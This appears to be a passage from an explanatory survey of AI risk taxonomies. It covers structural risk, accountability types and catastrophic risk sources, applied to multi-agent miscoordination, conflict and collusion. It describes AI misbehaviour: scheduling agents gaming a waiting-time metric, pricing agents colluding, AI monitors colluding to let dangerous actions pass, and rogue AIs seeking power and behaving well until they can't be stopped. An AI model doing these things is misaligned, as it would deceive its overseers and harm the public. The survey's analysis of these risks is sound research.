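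The distinction between misalignment and mistakes depends on a very broad idea of knowledge. Shah and colleagues count a model as knowingly causing harm even if training has given it an instinctive bias or led it to honestly believe that a harmful action is good. Google DeepMind's (2025) announcement of the paper uses "accidents" instead of "mistakes". This use of "accidents" excludes misalignment, whereas Zwetsloot and Dafoe's would include it.

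Misuse has a narrower meaning here too, because Shah and colleagues require the user to act against the developer's intent. Taken literally, this excludes a government that trains a system for its own attacks. Shah and colleagues don't claim to cover everything, and they say that the four areas are not a categorization.

Grey and Segerie mention multi-agent risks only among those that combine several causes or are hard to classify clearly. They also list collective action problems and accidents among their "amplifiers". They describe misalignment in two ways, as a system pursuing goals that differ from what people intended and as a system pursuing outcomes that conflict with human values, whatever its developers intended. An agent that faithfully helps a company to harm the public is misaligned only in the second sense.

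The *International AI Safety Report 2026* places the reliability of AI agents in its malfunctions category and uses "systemic" for the effects of widespread deployment. According to a footnote in the report, the European Union's AI Act uses the same word for risks of large-scale harm from general-purpose models. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) notes that the systemic risks in the EU's code of practice for such models include cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. A terrorist's use of AI to build a biological weapon is therefore classed as malicious use in the international report and as a systemic risk under the EU code.

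### Where miscoordination, conflict and collusion land

The scheme from Shah and colleagues is the most useful one for placing the three failure modes, because its definitions are the most precise.

#### Conflict

Conflict between agents that each serve their principal fits best under structural risks. When five agents exhaust a shared lake, each may be doing what its principal wants while knowing what the total catch will do to the lake. Then nobody has asked for the harm, no agent has disobeyed and no agent is ignorant, which rules out the other three areas. Shah and colleagues agree in general, saying in a footnote that most harms from failures of "multi-multi alignment", which concerns many AI systems serving many people, would be primarily structural.

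But on a literal reading of their definition, the lake's collapse in the fishing simulation described earlier isn't a structural harm, because a change in one agent's behaviour would have prevented it. Five agents that each take 12 fish per round empty the lake in the third round. If one of them cuts its catch to 10, the group takes 58 per round and the lake still runs out in the third round. But if one agent takes nothing, the other four take 48, the remaining 52 grow back to the full 100, and the lake survives.

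Shah and colleagues presumably don't mean to count a change that leaves one agent with no fish. If they don't, someone has to decide how much a single agent can reasonably be asked to sacrifice, and the definition doesn't help with that.

Some conflict comes from misuse rather than structure, as when a user tells an agent to extort money from someone against the developer's wishes. A war simulation by Rivera and colleagues (2024), which Hammond and colleagues describe, is harder to classify. AI agents controlled eight simulated countries, and all five language models tested showed some escalation, even from neutral starting conditions and with peaceful options available. If a real government wanted peace and its AI adviser escalated anyway, the failure would be misalignment or a mistake, depending on what the adviser knew. If the adviser escalated because escalation really did serve its government's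 interests, the failure would be structural.

#### Collusion

Collusion is mostly either a misalignment risk or a structural one, although it is misuse when a seller tells its pricing agent to fix prices against the developer's rules. It is misalignment when two pricing agents keep prices high while knowing that their developers don't want this. But Hammond and colleagues point out that systems may learn to collude simply because it is profitable. If an agent's owner asked only for profit, the agent has done what it was asked to do, and the risk is structural because the harm to consumers comes from the incentives in the market.

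This second case may not be structural by Shah and colleagues' definition, because a safety control on one pricing agent might be enough to prevent the harm. Collusion often needs every seller to take part, and if one of two sellers starts charging less, the high price is hard to maintain. In the shared lake, by contrast, one agent that fishes slightly less makes little difference.

The 20 hospital scheduling agents in the earlier example transfer patients to restart the waiting-time clock. If they know that the hospital group doesn't want this, they are misaligned. The harm might also seem structural, because fixing one agent would help only one clinic. But if all 20 agents are copies of one model, retraining that model would fix them all. Whether changing "one system" prevents the harm therefore depends on whether "system" means a single running copy or the model behind it.

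#### Miscoordination

Miscoordination falls between mistakes and structural risks. In the driving experiment described earlier, the models trained on American and Indian rules usually blocked the ambulance. The result looks like a mistake because neither model could predict what the other would do, but each followed its own country's rules correctly, so it is hard to say which was wrong.

A diagram in Shah and colleagues' paper summarizes structural risks as harms "where no single agent is at fault", which fits the blocked ambulance. But their full definition excludes this case, because retraining either model on the other's rules would have cleared the road.

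*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes coordination failures among those that can emerge from interactions between agents "rather than from any individual agent". It also calls for developers to set rules for how agents delegate tasks and share context, and for deployers to test agents together, even if each has passed its own safety evaluation. A failure that sounds structural, because no single agent is faulty, can therefore still be the responsibility of particular people.

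### Negligence and blame

Krueger (2023) objects to both labels in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*. ("X-risk" is short for existential risk, which threatens humanity's survival or long-term future.) Krueger argues that calling an AI catastrophe an accident makes it sound unpredictable and absolves the people who built or deployed the system, even though they should have known better. Krueger also objects to "misuse" because it suggests a villain, and almost nobody wants to destroy the world. Krueger thinks the more realistic danger is that somewhat selfish people will accept some risk of catastrophe in exchange for a large personal benefit.

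Rohin Shah, who later led the DeepMind paper, replied that the words suggest the opposite to him. People describe the Boeing 737 MAX crashes as accidents and still blame Boeing. To him, "structural" suggests that no particular person or organization was in the wrong. Krueger called this a good point, but worried that talk of accidents leads people to think developers only need to be more careful, when their incentives will push them to be less careful.

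Krueger and Shah seem to agree that developers can deserve blame but disagree about what "structural" implies. Krueger holds that a company that cuts corners on safety because its rivals do is negligent and also part of a structural problem. For Shah, "structural" is a poor description of this case because the negligent company is at fault. The diagram in the 2025 paper matches Shah's reading, reserving the term for harms where no single agent is at fault.

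In the same discussion, Steven Byrnes defended a broad use of "accident" for any bad outcome that follows when an AI system does something its designers never wanted, however reckless they were. He thought this would help newcomers, who often assume that warnings about AI refer to people using it to kill. But he agreed that accident and misuse don't cover everything. Suppose two countries fight a war with advanced AI systems, each system does what its generals want, and humanity dies in the crossfire. No system has malfunctioned, and neither side is necessarily a bad actor. Under Hammond and colleagues' definition, this is conflict if both sides would have preferred to survive.

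Krueger's negligent developers and Byrnes's war pose different problems for the old division. Finer distinctions about blame could solve the first. A commenter on an earlier post suggested borrowing them from law, which separates intended harm from known side effects, recklessness, negligence and true accidents. On that scale, the Uber engineers' decision looks more like recklessness or negligence than a true accident. These distinctions help less with the war, because one could judge each general's state of mind correctly and still miss that the danger came from the fighting between the two sides.

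### A category or a way of looking

That earlier post, *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, by Sam Clarke with Jess Whittlestone, argues that structural risk is primarily a perspective, not a fixed list of risks. Taking this perspective means examining any risk for incentives that lead even competent, well-meaning people to do harmful things. The Uber crash, for example, was partly an accident but also had structural causes. Researchers may also release a powerful model to build their reputations, and other people may then use it to spread misinformation. The harm is misuse, but the researchers' incentives helped make it possible.

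Clarke and Whittlestone say that if structure is a perspective, it makes no sense to ask what proportion of AI risk is structural. Suppose self-driving cars cause ten crashes a year. Better incentives for engineers would prevent eight of them, and better software would prevent nine. One could then call 80% of the risk structural and 90% of it accidental, which adds up to 170%. Both figures are useful, but each measures what one policy would achieve, not a share of a total. Clarke and Whittlestone recommend asking questions such as how much a change in incentives would reduce a given risk.

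Krueger recommends their post as a primer, but he also writes that the large majority of existential risk from AI is structural. They think this claim first needs a definition of structural risk. They allow that one could define structural risks as those for which structural causes are especially important, as long as people accept vague boundaries.

Clarke later became more doubtful about categories. In a comment under the post, he wrote that things can go wrong because of malice, incompetence or incentives, and that the cause is often a complicated mixture of all three. An event could be called an accident if mostly due to incompetence, misuse if mostly due to malice, and structural if mostly due to incentives, but he found it unclear what "mostly" means and thought the labels probably added confusion.

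Some of this confusion comes from the word "structural". *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, traces multi-agent risks to incentives, which can lead to conflict or collusion, and to the structure of multi-agent systems, which can lead to problems such as cascading failures. Zwetsloot and Dafoe, by contrast, count incentives as part of the structure.

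Chin uses the word in another sense, for harms that unfold through feedback loops and cascades. He describes each risk along seven dimensions instead of assigning it to a single category, so nobody has to decide which cause mattered most. The dimensions include whether anyone intends the harm, whether one or several agents are involved, and whether the harm unfolds linearly or through feedback. The case of the two robots that block each other in a corridor is unintentional, multi-agent and linear, while that of the two Amazon pricing programs that drove up a textbook's price is unintentional, multi-agent and non-linear. The method is much more complicated than a short list, because six dimensions have two options each and one has three, which makes 192 possible combinations.

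The perspective view works well for risks with several causes. If a company releases a misaligned model early because it is racing a competitor, Shah and colleagues can work on the misalignment and leave the race to governments. Their decision to set structural risks aside then limits only which remedies they study. They expect many cases to be mixed like this and recommend combining safeguards from each area involved.

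But some risks involve no malice, misalignment or mistake that anyone could fix. Examples include Byrnes's war and conflict between agents that faithfully serve different principals. Clarke and Whittlestone also recognize such cases, including stories in which competent, well-meaning people gradually hand control to AI systems because they would otherwise fall behind economically or militarily. For these risks, "structural" does work as a category, and a developer who sets structural remedies aside leaves the whole risk unaddressed.

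## Sorting societal-scale risks by who is accountable

Krueger and Shah disagreed about whether calling a risk "structural" excuses the people who built the AI. Critch and Russell classify risks by who is responsible for them.

### Five questions and six types

Critch and Russell classify societal-scale harm from an AI technology by asking up to five yes-or-no questions about the technology's creators. A "no" assigns the harm to a type, and a "yes" leads to the next question.

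| Question | Answer | Type | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is one unified group primarily accountable for the technology? | No | 1. Diffusion of responsibility | Trading programs from many firms interact and crash the stock market |
| Do the creators expect a major impact on society? | No | 2. Bigger than expected | A free advice chatbot becomes so popular that whole groups of friends quit their jobs |
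| Do they expect a substantial risk to society? | No | 3. Worse than expected | An email assistant learns to make its users anxious, because anxious users accept more of its suggestions |
| Do they intend to harm anyone? | No | 4. Willful indifference | A company ignores employees who warn that its profitable software creates problems for users |
| Are they state actors? | No | 5. Criminal weaponization | Terrorists modify delivery drones to carry explosives |
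| Are they state actors? | Yes | 6. State weaponization | An army uses armed drones for mass killing |

Critch and Russell want their types to help people find remedies. For Type 2, they propose systems that predict and limit their own effects on society. For Type 4, they recommend outside audits, which require AI systems that auditors can understand. For Type 5, they discuss scrambling a program's code so that criminals can't remove its safeguards.

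The order of the questions matters because each case gets its type at the first "no". Suppose a small gang writes a program to steal from a few hundred people, but it spreads to millions of computers and shuts down hospitals. The gang intended harm but didn't expect a major impact on society, so the case falls under Type 2 rather than criminal weaponization. The question about state actors comes up only when the creators intend harm, so a government agency that knowingly tolerates harmful side effects falls under Type 4, alongside indifferent companies.

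### Why diffusion of responsibility comes first

Critch and Russell's decision tree is exhaustive only if every question has an answer for each case that reaches it. If two companies' systems interact and only one company expected harm, "Do the creators expect harm?" has no single answer. The tree's first question separates out such cases, so the later questions always concern one group.

The drawback is that Type 1 includes every harm that doesn't fit the other five types, so the label doesn't show whether the groups involved were careful, careless or malicious. Critch and Russell also give each harm only one type, so their tree, unlike an engineer's fault tree, can't show that a disaster requires two failures at once, such as the loss of a main pump and its backup.

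The tree's predecessor, in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) by Critch and David Krueger, covers only AI that humanity could not survive. Critch and Krueger also begin by asking whether a single team was primarily responsible for developing the technology. If so, they ask whether the team failed to recognize that the technology would be unstoppable, failed to recognize that it would be deadly, or never agreed to its release. If none of these applies, the team released it voluntarily.

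In their example of a case without a single responsible team, group A deploys a powerful system that lacks one key ability. Group B publishes an algorithm, which group A's system finds and uses to gain that ability. Neither group built the dangerous system alone, and neither had reason to test the combination.

Critch and Krueger also list a second tier, which they say isn't exhaustive, of social conditions that make these events more likely, such as races between developers and the economic displacement of people. The two tiers resemble Hammond and colleagues' division between failure modes and risk factors. Critch and Russell dropped the second tier, and competition between companies appears in their paper only as part of particular stories.

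### The production web

The best-known of these stories is about a "production web" of automated companies. Critch told it in a 2021 post, *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, before he and Russell used it to illustrate Type 1.

In the story, competing technology companies sell AI "management assistants" that turn out to be able to do most of a manager's job. Companies that keep people in charge fall behind, and eventually almost every company either automates fully or shuts down. Automated companies in materials, construction, utilities, freight and manufacturing begin to trade mainly with one another, until together they can produce everything they need. At first, most people benefit from cheaper goods and generous severance packages. But even the companies' boards gradually lose track of whether the companies still serve people. By the time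 everyone is sure they don't, the companies are using up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, and people depend on them too much to shut them down easily.

Most of the individual decisions in this story are reasonable. A manager saves time by letting software handle a task it does well, and a company gains by trading with partners that answer in seconds. Critch and Russell point out that companies automate their own work to become faster and also prefer to deal with other automated companies, so competition removes people in both ways. Nobody can stop this alone, because a company or country that slows down loses business to the others, and people fail to agree on when to slow down together. Once the companies can supply one another, they no longer need people as workers or customers, so they have no commercial reason to protect them.

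The 2021 post tells three versions of the story, all with the same result. In the first, companies start by automating management, and they stop using banks. In the second, they start with engineering. In the third, banks automate themselves to keep up. Critch compares this to a group of people walking to a restaurant. If something distracts one of them, the rest keep going and that person catches up, and it doesn't much matter who walks in front.

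Critch says one could explain the disaster either by the combined behaviour of many agents or by the competitive pressure to produce. He considers both explanations valid, but the first suggests giving every agent a strong preference against harming humanity, while the second suggests reducing the pressure. If he is right that the outcome hardly depends on who takes which step, finding out who is accountable won't help much with prevention. Assigning the story to Type 1 rules out a single culprit, but identifying competition as the cause takes a separate analysis.

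The disaster in the story also may not require many companies. An AI that really served its company's shareholders presumably wouldn't let their drinking water run out. In the 2023 version, the systems learn a mixture of goals, such as profit and market share, by imitating business leaders, which sounds like ordinary misalignment.

But the story can also happen without misalignment. Suppose every board knows that its AI makes better decisions when people check them, but drops the checks because its rivals have. Each AI then does as its board says, although all the boards would prefer that everyone kept the checks. Hammond and colleagues would call this conflict, but would treat a company's badly chosen goals as an alignment problem. Under Critch and Russell's classification, both versions are Type 1 because both involve many creators.

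### Counting people and systems

Critch and Russell also distinguish situations by how many people delegate to how many AI systems, listing the number of people first. In single/single delegation, one person relies on one system, such as a personal assistant. In multi/single delegation, several people rely on the same system, such as an assistant for a whole office. In multi/multi delegation, many people rely on many systems, and the systems can end up in a prisoner's dilemma where each undoes the others' work.

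These terms come from Critch and Krueger, whose "multiplicity thesis" is that the numbers of people and AI systems involved tend to grow. They argue that once one person can delegate effectively to a powerful AI system, outsiders will want a share of control, and its creators may disagree about how to use it. The creators can also make money by selling copies, and rivals will try to build their own. Critch and Krueger conclude that studying only one person with one system, as most work on catastrophic AI risk had done, would be misleading.

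Critch and Krueger acknowledge a more optimistic view, that people could coordinate their use of such systems through ordinary politics, as countries did when they signed the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals only 14 years after scientists discovered the problem. They don't try to settle whether this would work for AI, but they think it wise to prepare technical solutions in case it doesn't.

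They also have a fourth category, single/multi delegation, in which one person or institution uses several systems, but Critch and Russell leave it out. The omission matters for multi-agent risk because agents that serve a single principal are the most likely to share a goal, and so to be at risk of miscoordination.

The delegation types don't match the six risk types, because the delegation types count the people a system serves, while the tree is about the people who created it. If one company sells the same negotiating agent to two rival exporters, the delegation is multi/multi but the technology has a single creator.

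### Different makers and different goals

When agents come from separate developers, miscoordination, conflict and collusion all tend to fall under Critch and Russell's Type 1, diffusion of responsibility, if the harm is large enough. Self-driving cars whose makers chose incompatible rules might block a country's roads. Fishing agents from several suppliers might empty an ocean of fish, and pricing agents from several suppliers might raise the price of food.

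If one developer supplies every agent, the same failures fall under Types 2 to 4 instead, depending on what the developer expected. Critch and Russell give a Type 2 example that resembles miscoordination. If a chatbot persuades one person to have lunch in Central Park, that person has a relaxing walk, but if a million copies each persuade someone, the park becomes terribly crowded. They propose that each copy have a rough estimate of how many others are running and act more cautiously when there are many.

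Collusion between one developer's pricing agents would be Type 3 if the developer expected the agents to transform retail but didn't foresee the collusion. It would be Type 4 if the developer noticed the collusion and kept selling the agents. It would probably be Type 4 even if the developer designed the agents to collude, because Critch and Russell's Type 4 includes harm that is a side effect of seeking profit.

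To see how the two schemes differ, suppose a city owns 50,000 home batteries that each draw 5 kilowatts while charging, and the grid can spare 100 megawatts at night. If all the batteries charge in the same hour, they draw 250 megawatts and cause a regional blackout. If they charge in three equal groups at different times, each group draws about 83 megawatts, which the grid can supply. An AI agent controls each battery, and all the agents have the same goal of filling every battery by morning without a blackout, but they all choose the same hour.

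The miscoordination in this case is Type 3 if a single company built all the agents and expected them to greatly improve the power supply, and Type 1 if five companies each built 10,000 of them.

The reverse happens if the five companies stay the same but the goals change. Suppose each battery belongs to a household that wants to charge in the cheapest hour. Every household would still prefer taking turns to a blackout, so the failure is now conflict, but it remains Type 1.

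| Who built the agents | What the agents want | Sorted by goals | Sorted by accountability |
|---|---|---|---|
| One company | All batteries full, no blackout | Miscoordination | Type 3 |
| Five companies | All batteries full, no blackout | Miscoordination | Type 1 |
| Five companies | The cheapest hour for their own household | Conflict | Type 1 |

Preventing the blackout requires knowing how many companies are responsible for the agents and whether the agents share a goal. A single company can fix all its agents with one update, while five companies need a common standard or a regulator. Agents with the same goal have no reason to ignore a charging schedule, but if each agent is set to charge in the cheapest hour, higher prices or penalties may be needed to make them follow it.

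### What counts as a unified group

The tree's main weakness is that its first question depends on where one draws the boundaries of a group. Critch and Russell give companies, militaries and social movements as examples of unified groups. But members of a social movement may disagree about almost everything, and two companies with a detailed contract can act much like a single group.

Critch and Krueger faced the same problem with delegation. They count an institution as a single stakeholder if it is organized enough, and in enough agreement, for an AI system to treat it as one person, but they don't specify how to tell when an institution meets this condition.

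In the battery example, suppose the five companies work under one contract and the city approves all their designs. One could then call the city and its contractors a unified group, which would move the blackout from Type 1 to Type 3 without any change to the agents. One could also treat the team that trained a model and the team that sold it as separate groups, even if both belong to one company. The more narrowly one draws the boundaries, the more harms count as Type 1, from almost none to nearly all.

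Critch and Russell also aren't consistent about whether the group must have created the technology or used it. Their first question is about its creators, but they describe Type 1 as covering cases where nobody is uniquely accountable for its "creation or use". This difference matters in one of their stories, in which scientists release a free algorithm that predicts whether a person will be arrested. Employers use it to reject applicants and police use it to choose suspects. Some of the rejected applicants turn to theft because they can't find work, and their arrests lead the algorithm to predict more arrests.

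Critch and Russell put this story under Type 1. But the scientists seem to be a unified group of creators, so the story would belong under a later type if only creation mattered. Critch and Russell put the popular advice chatbot under Type 2, even though it is also a free tool that spreads among many users.

The same problem affects the delivery drones. The engineers who designed them intended no harm, so the case is criminal weaponization only if the terrorists who modified them count as creators. Otherwise it could be Type 2, which includes the "unexpected repurposing of a research prototype".

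It would help to ask who controlled a particular decision, such as releasing a model or connecting it to the power grid. The answer might differ between decisions, but people using the tree would know which group they were talking about.

### Liability for several agents

Hammond and colleagues comment only briefly on Critch and Russell's work. They call its stories illuminating but prefer more concrete, smaller-scale examples. They discuss accountability elsewhere, including who should pay when several agents cause harm.

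Hammond and colleagues describe two legal problems. First, it may be unclear who is liable even when only one agent is involved, because liability often requires that someone failed to take reasonable care, and courts have said little about what developers and users should expect from AI agents. Second, even if that is settled, a court may still have to divide responsibility among several agents. They suggest that joint and several liability, an existing legal rule, could help with the second problem.

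Suppose a court finds three developers responsible for a loss of $10 million, with shares of 50%, 30% and 20%. Under joint and several liability, the victims can collect the full amount from any one of them, so they get paid even if one developer is bankrupt. The developer that pays can then try to recover the others' shares. Several groups can therefore be liable for a Type 1 harm even though no single group is primarily accountable.

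*Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) draws a distinction similar to the one in the tree's first question. A software provider is usually liable for harm its own agents cause. If a system combines agents from different providers, courts may hold each provider separately liable or divide liability according to how much each contributed.

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) gives several reasons why it can be difficult to determine who is accountable. If one compromised agent sets off a chain of failures through a network of well-behaved agents, there may be no proximate cause, meaning a cause connected closely enough to the harm for the law to assign responsibility. If agents start to collude without being told to, there may be no intent to attribute to anyone. If an attacker combines several models, each may work as specified, which makes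 it hard to claim that a product was defective.

When the developers are separate, all these cases could be Type 1, but each makes a different kind of legal claim harder. Type 1 would be more useful to a court if it distinguished a missing cause from a missing intent or a missing defect. Sorting by goals would partly do this, because it separates collusion from the other two.

*Acting with AI* (2026) objects that blame in public debate tends to fall on either the user who gave an instruction or the company that built the system. The law can already divide liability, but the paper argues that the law lacks a principled way to analyse harms that emerge from a long interaction. The paper proposes looking for the point where the interaction departed from what the user had authorized.

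That may work for one person and one agent, but it is harder to apply on platforms where agents mainly interact with other agents. *Operational Agency* (2026) considers an agent that picks up a harmful strategy from thousands of others, each with its own developer and user. The first agent's behaviour may not be traceable to any one person's choices. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, reportedly had 1.5 million agents in early 2026.

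A legislature could respond by making the platform's operator liable. This could compensate victims and encourage the people who build and run agents to be more careful, which are the two aims *Governing AI Agents* (2025) gives for liability. It might also move some harms out of Type 1, at least if accountability for a technology's use counts, because the law would create an accountable group where there was none.

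## Sorting catastrophic risks by four sources

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) classifies risks by where the danger comes from, whereas Critch and Russell classify them by who is accountable for the harmful technology. It covers only the largest-scale dangers and names four sources. In malicious use, people deliberately use AI to cause harm. In an AI race, competition pushes companies and countries to deploy unsafe AI or hand control to it. Organizational risks are accidents that arise from the complexity of AI and of the organizations that develop it. Rogue AIs are systems that pursue goals against people's interests.

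Hendrycks and colleagues describe the cause of malicious use as intentional, of the AI race as environmental or structural, of organizational risks as accidental, and of rogue AIs as internal. They cite Yampolskiy's taxonomy, which Critch and Russell criticize. Malicious use corresponds roughly to misuse, and rogue AIs to misalignment. The other two sources cover competitive pressure and careless developers. Krueger thought the old division into accidents and misuse obscured both.

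### From source to catastrophe

Malicious use becomes more dangerous as AI gives more people the skills to cause harm. Hendrycks and colleagues cite an estimate that 30,000 people have the training and equipment to create new pathogens, and they expect AI assistants to increase that number greatly. A single attacker could start a pandemic that spreads faster than governments can respond. If each of the 30,000 had a one-in-a-million chance per year of releasing a pathogen, the chance that at least one would do so is about 3% per year. With a hundred times as many people, it rises to about 95%.

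To reduce this risk, Hendrycks and colleagues propose better biosecurity, restricted access to the most dangerous models, tools that detect misuse, and legal liability for developers. They warn that governments could make these restrictions too strict. If only a trusted few control powerful AI, they could use it to entrench their power, which Hendrycks and colleagues also count as malicious use.

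An AI race makes dangerous choices seem reasonable. Military leaders might think that giving weapons more autonomy carries a 10% risk of losing control of them, but that not doing so carries a 99% risk of losing a war. They may then accept the 10% risk, even if it is a risk of human extinction. If a rival reasons the same way and the two risks are independent, the chance that at least one side loses control is 19%, and neither side has gained much of an advantage. The proposed remedies are safety regulation that binds all competitors, international agreements, and perhaps public control of general-purpose AI. Countries could, for example, develop advanced AI together, much as they study particle physics at CERN.

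Organizational accidents can happen even without an AI race. Hendrycks and colleagues draw on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that accidents are normal in complex systems because the parts interact in ways nobody foresaw. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a maintenance tag covered the lights that would have shown operators that a valve was closed. At OpenAI, researchers once accidentally flipped the sign of a reward, and a system they were training to be helpful learned overnight to produce hateful and sexually explicit text. A small slip like this can become a disaster if an organization ignores warnings or has no second safeguard. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore recommend outside teams that look for flaws, internal audits, a chief risk officer and strong information security.

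An AI goes rogue when it acquires a goal that people didn't intend. It may exploit a flawed measure of success, as when an AI in a boat-racing game kept hitting the same three targets for points and never finished the race. Its goals may also drift as it adapts to its surroundings. Since power is useful for almost any goal, the AI may try to gain more of it, and it may behave well until people can no longer stop it. The proposed remedies here are more technical, such as research on making models honest and understanding how they work internally. Hendrycks and colleagues also want to keep AI out of critical infrastructure where shutting it down would be very disruptive, and they want countries to agree on a shared off-switch.

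### How bad is catastrophic?

Hendrycks and colleagues describe catastrophes as having "devastating consequences for vast numbers of people", but they give no number. Chin gives several million deaths and severe disruption to the global order as examples of catastrophic scale. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, set the threshold at 100 million deaths or something comparably bad. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that at least matches the most competent humans in every cognitive domain.) A disaster that killed 20 million people and had no other effects would be catastrophic by Chin's standard but not by theirs.

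Each of these thresholds excludes most of the multi-agent failures discussed so far, including the blocked ambulance, the $24 million textbook and the pricing programs at German petrol stations. Each also excludes some of the harms that Critch and Russell include, such as the crowd that a million chatbots send to Central Park.

But Hendrycks and colleagues apply their threshold to what a harm could become as well as what it is now. Disinformation and cyberattacks are on their list because they could contribute to permanent totalitarian rule or to war. The flash crash of 2010 appears for a similar reason. A trillion dollars of stock value vanished within minutes and the market quickly recovered, but a similar feedback loop between automated weapons could start a "flash war" before anyone could intervene. To include a multi-agent failure, someone therefore has to describe plausible steps by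 which it would grow, which is easier for weapons than for petrol prices.

### Racing governments and fighting agents

Competition matters in both this list and Hammond and colleagues' scheme, but the competitors are mainly companies and countries in the first and AI agents in the second.

Otherwise, an AI race looks a lot like conflict in Hammond and colleagues' sense. Hendrycks and colleagues describe it as leading to unsafe deployment even though this is in no one's best interest. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give the payoffs for two countries as supporters of racing see them. Each country gets 3 if neither races and 2 if both do. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. As with the fishing fleets, this is a prisoner's dilemma, so both countries race and get 2, which would be conflict if they were AI agents.

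An arms race between governments is a conflict among principals, and their agents may or may not continue it. Suppose two governments rush to train powerful AI systems and skip safety tests, and one loses control of its system. The two systems never interact, so Hammond and colleagues' scope rule excludes this disaster.

Now suppose both governments let their systems retaliate automatically, as in one of Hendrycks and colleagues' stories. One system malfunctions and detects a nonexistent attack. It strikes back, the other side's system responds, and the exchange is over before anyone works out how it started. The race between governments has then also become a conflict between agents.

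Agents can also come into conflict when their principals aren't racing. Two friendly countries might let AI agents manage a river they share. The agents could threaten to withhold water, then do so until both countries lose their harvests. Hammond and colleagues would classify this as conflict, but it has no obvious place among the four sources. A treaty against racing might have prevented the first two disasters, but it wouldn't help here, because the agents need better ways to reach and keep agreements.

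Hendrycks and colleagues do discuss competition between AI systems in their section on evolution. They argue that natural selection will act on AI because systems differ, developers build new systems from successful old ones, and some systems spread more than others. An AI that breaks the law without getting caught has more options than one that never breaks it, so competition may favour the first. The selection pressures that Hammond and colleagues describe work in much the same way. But Hendrycks and colleagues' main worry here is that people will lose control to AI systems, which could happen even if those systems cooperate well with one another.

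Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum dispute that a race has the payoffs given above. They argue that racing raises catastrophic risks for the winner too, that building AGI first may not allow a country to dominate the others, and that a country can influence whether its rivals race. Suppose racing alone is worth only 2 instead of 4. Each country then does best by doing what it expects its rival to do. Both would still be worse off if both raced than if both held back, but each would mainly need assurance about the other's plans, because neither would gain by breaking an agreement that the other kept.

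### Where collusion and miscoordination go

Collusion does not fit neatly under any of the four sources. It involves too much cooperation between agents, so it does not belong with races, which are dangerous because competitors cooperate too little. The closest match is rogue AIs, because Hendrycks and colleagues consider the possibility that groups of AI systems might go rogue. For example, interacting agents could imitate one another and develop collective goals that nobody gave them.

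This works fairly well for the 20 hospital scheduling agents that transfer patients to restart the waiting-time clock. They exploit a flawed measure of success, much as the AI in the boat race did. Pricing agents are harder to place because, if their owners asked only for profit, agents that keep prices high act against consumers' interests but not their owners'. Hendrycks and colleagues say that rogue AIs pursue goals "against our interests", but they don't specify whose interests count in such a case.

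Treating collusion as a problem of rogue AIs can also lead to the wrong remedy. Hendrycks and colleagues note that AI systems increasingly oversee other AI systems, and propose research to make the overseers harder to exploit. That helps if an AI tries to trick its overseer, but not if the overseer is willing to cooperate with it. They also recommend several layers of defence that compensate for one another's weaknesses. If three AI monitors each miss 10% of dangerous actions, and their mistakes are independent, only 0.1% of those actions get past all three. If the monitors collude, they could let every dangerous action through.

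Miscoordination fits only under organizational risks, and only if the harm is large enough. Perrow's idea that sound parts can interact badly describes it well. Suppose one company built all the agents in the earlier example, where 50,000 home batteries charge in the same hour and cause a blackout. The company intended no harm and its agents had the right goal, but it should have tested them together.

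Some remedies for organizational risks would help with this. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend loose coupling, which means separating the parts of a system so that a failure in one is less likely to spread. If the city divided its power grid into sections, a fault in one might not black out the rest. They also recommend redundancy, but it could cause new miscoordination. If two backup agents each notice that the grid is 10 megawatts short and each add 10 megawatts, the grid will have 10 megawatts too many.

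The bigger problem is that audits and chief risk officers work within one organization. If five companies built the battery agents, all five could have excellent safety cultures and their agents could still all choose the same hour.

### Sources that feed one another

Hendrycks and colleagues stress that the four sources interact. In one of their examples, a corporate race leads a company to spend less on information security, its model leaks, and someone malicious obtains it. They call the four causes "proximate", which normally means closest to the harm, but in this example the race is the cause furthest from the harm. Sorting strictly by proximate cause would classify this as malicious use and leave out the race.

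The paper's fictional stories are similarly hard to sort. In the story about malicious use, an extremist group uses a leaked model to design a deadly virus. In the story about organizational risks, a company overrules its chief risk officer, and terrorists use its new model to steal nuclear and biological secrets. In both stories, an organization fails to keep a dangerous model safe and a group wants to do harm. In the second, an executive also defends the company's safeguards by saying its competitors have done much less.

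The four sources therefore aren't separate shares of the total risk, much as Clarke and Whittlestone argued about structural risk. In the leaked model example, either ending the race or improving information security could prevent the attack, so the attack would count towards both sources.

Hendrycks and colleagues claim that failing to stop AI races would be the most likely cause of an existential catastrophe. Even if they are right, many catastrophes could still involve rogue AIs or malicious use, because a race could make both more likely.

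Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum avoid this ambiguity by leaving racing off their own list of catastrophic risks and arguing that it increases them. Their list has five entries:

- Misaligned AGI takes power from humanity.
- A person or group uses aligned AGI to dominate the world.
- A country starts a war to stop a rival from building AGI.
- Repeated disruptions weaken societies until they collapse.
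- People gradually hand power to AI systems, even though each system does what its users want.

This arrangement makes it easier to estimate how much risk a race adds, because one can compare how likely each outcome is with and without the race. The entries can still overlap, since a war over AGI could also be one of the disruptions that lead to collapse.

Chin objects more broadly that several overviews of catastrophic or existential AI risks, including the four-source list, seem "fairly subjective" in their coverage and categories. The overviews he cites divide the risks into two, three, four or six types. The criticism is fair if the list is meant to give each risk one correct place. But Hendrycks and colleagues wrote for a wide audience and introduced the list to help orient the discussion. They describe its entries as sources that "warrant intervention", and a list of places to intervene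 can be useful even if one disaster involves several of them.

### Sorting research instead of risks

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) had already divided research on the safety of machine learning (ML) into a different set of four categories. Robustness research helps systems withstand attacks and unusual events. Monitoring research helps people detect misuse and discover unexpected behaviour in models. Alignment research aims to build models that represent and safely pursue human values. Systemic safety research uses ML to reduce dangers in a system's surroundings, such as cyberattacks.

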